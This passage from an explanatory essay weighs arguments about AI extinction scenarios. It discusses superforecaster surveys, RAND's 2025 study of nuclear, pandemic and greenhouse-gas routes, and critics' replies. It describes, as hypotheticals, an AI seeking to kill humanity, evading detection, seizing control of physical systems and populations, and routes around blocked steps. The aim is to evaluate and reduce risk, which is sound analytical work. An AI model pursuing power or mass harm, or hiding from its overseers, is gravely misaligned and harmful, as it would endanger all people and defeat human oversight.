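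The researchers also compared their questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Among those due to be settled by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters. These were some of the results:

| Question | Average share of superforecasters' uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffective response, by 2050? | 6.3% |
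| Will AI systems block many people's access to money, voting, travel or other basic services by 2030? | 3.6% |
| Will developers have to disable a power-seeking AI at great cost by 2050? | 1.6% |
| Best-scoring question from the forecasting websites | 0.3% |

The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction would rise about 23-fold if the event in the first question happened. This fits the ratio comparison, where they differed most from Carlsmith on whether people could stop AI systems that had begun to do enormous damage.

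The exact ranking is unreliable. McCaslin and colleagues caution that one person's strong opinion can dominate the average of such a small group, and that each question had at least one respondent who found it almost useless. Their first round of selection was also a poor guide to what the experts would value, since a question they had picked at random from the bottom half came second in the experts' ranking of questions for 2030. All the scores also depend on people predicting how imagined surprises would change their minds, which is hard.

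### Looking for steps that are impossible

A critic can also look for a required step that is impossible. Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, took this approach in a 2025 study of human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove this by assuming that an AI wanted to kill everyone and asking whether it could succeed.

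They studied three methods:

- Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.
- A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. A combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
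- A few hundred megatons of especially powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. That is less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year, but an AI would have to organise production without anyone stopping it.

The RAND team considered only the nuclear path implausible and could not rule out the disease path. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they called the greenhouse gas scenario "a true extinction threat" that could disprove their hypothesis, though they were unsure how AI would help cause it.

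The study also identified four things an AI would need in every scenario: the goal of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to get human help while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep working after its human maintainers had died. Like A in the two-path example, each would be a good target for a critic, because refuting it would remove all three paths. But Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

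His recommendations include cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most dangerous greenhouse gases and improving the detection of pandemics. These measures also protect against disasters unrelated to AI. But if the only aim were to prevent extinction by AI, blocking one of the four shared requirements would help more than blocking any single method.

### Other versions of a refuted step

Refuting one version of a step may not rule out the others, because a method that fails alone can still be a step in another path. RAND's argument about nuclear war, for example, shows only that nuclear weapons alone would probably not kill everyone. The Sociable quotes the RAND team's observation that a disease might not need to kill more than 99% of people if an attacker also launched nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres.

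B and C in the two-path example could likewise be two versions of the same step, "an attack succeeds". Refuting B lowers the probability of that step from 44% to 30%. To bring it to zero, a critic has to refute the least demanding version that would still cause the catastrophe. For Carlsmith's fifth step, the critic would have to rule out every way AI systems could take power from nearly everyone, not just one proposed weapon.

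A general objection is more useful than a technical detail because it may also apply to versions of a scenario that nobody has listed. Vermeer's team began with the idea that humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered to exterminate. If that is right, many unfamiliar weapons are also less dangerous, especially ones that have to work quickly.

### Adversaries that change course

Importance measures usually treat each step's probability as fixed, but an attacker may respond to a blocked step by switching to another. Suppose that blocking B makes the attacker put more effort into C, raising C's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.4. The total risk then falls from 22% to 20%, instead of to the 15% expected if C's chance had stayed at 0.3.

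In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory sees no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods that the RAND study examined. It also argues that the AI could take control first and kill people later, by any method and over any length of time. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, so an attacker may need to kill only a tiny fraction of a population to control it.

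An AI taking this path would not have to hunt down isolated survivors in the middle of a war. If people still worked for it, it might not need to run without human maintainers until much later, so this requirement, which RAND found in every scenario, might not apply at the start. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy their country, and the example doesn't show that an AI could occupy one. When a commenter on the reply asked for a concrete strategy, the response was that an AI in control could order some people to kill others. This assumes that the AI has already taken control, which is the hardest step.

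A critic can't fairly demand a complete plan from everyone who argues that the AI would find another way, since a more capable opponent may find a method that nobody has thought of. But people who make this argument need some reason to think another way exists. If they can answer every refutation without one, the scenario becomes impossible to test.

An AI system can't get around the steps that must happen before it exists, such as a company deciding to build it. This is a reason to look for shared steps early in a scenario, even if they are more probable than later ones. But people can still get around those steps. If one company decides not to build a dangerous system, a competitor may build it instead.
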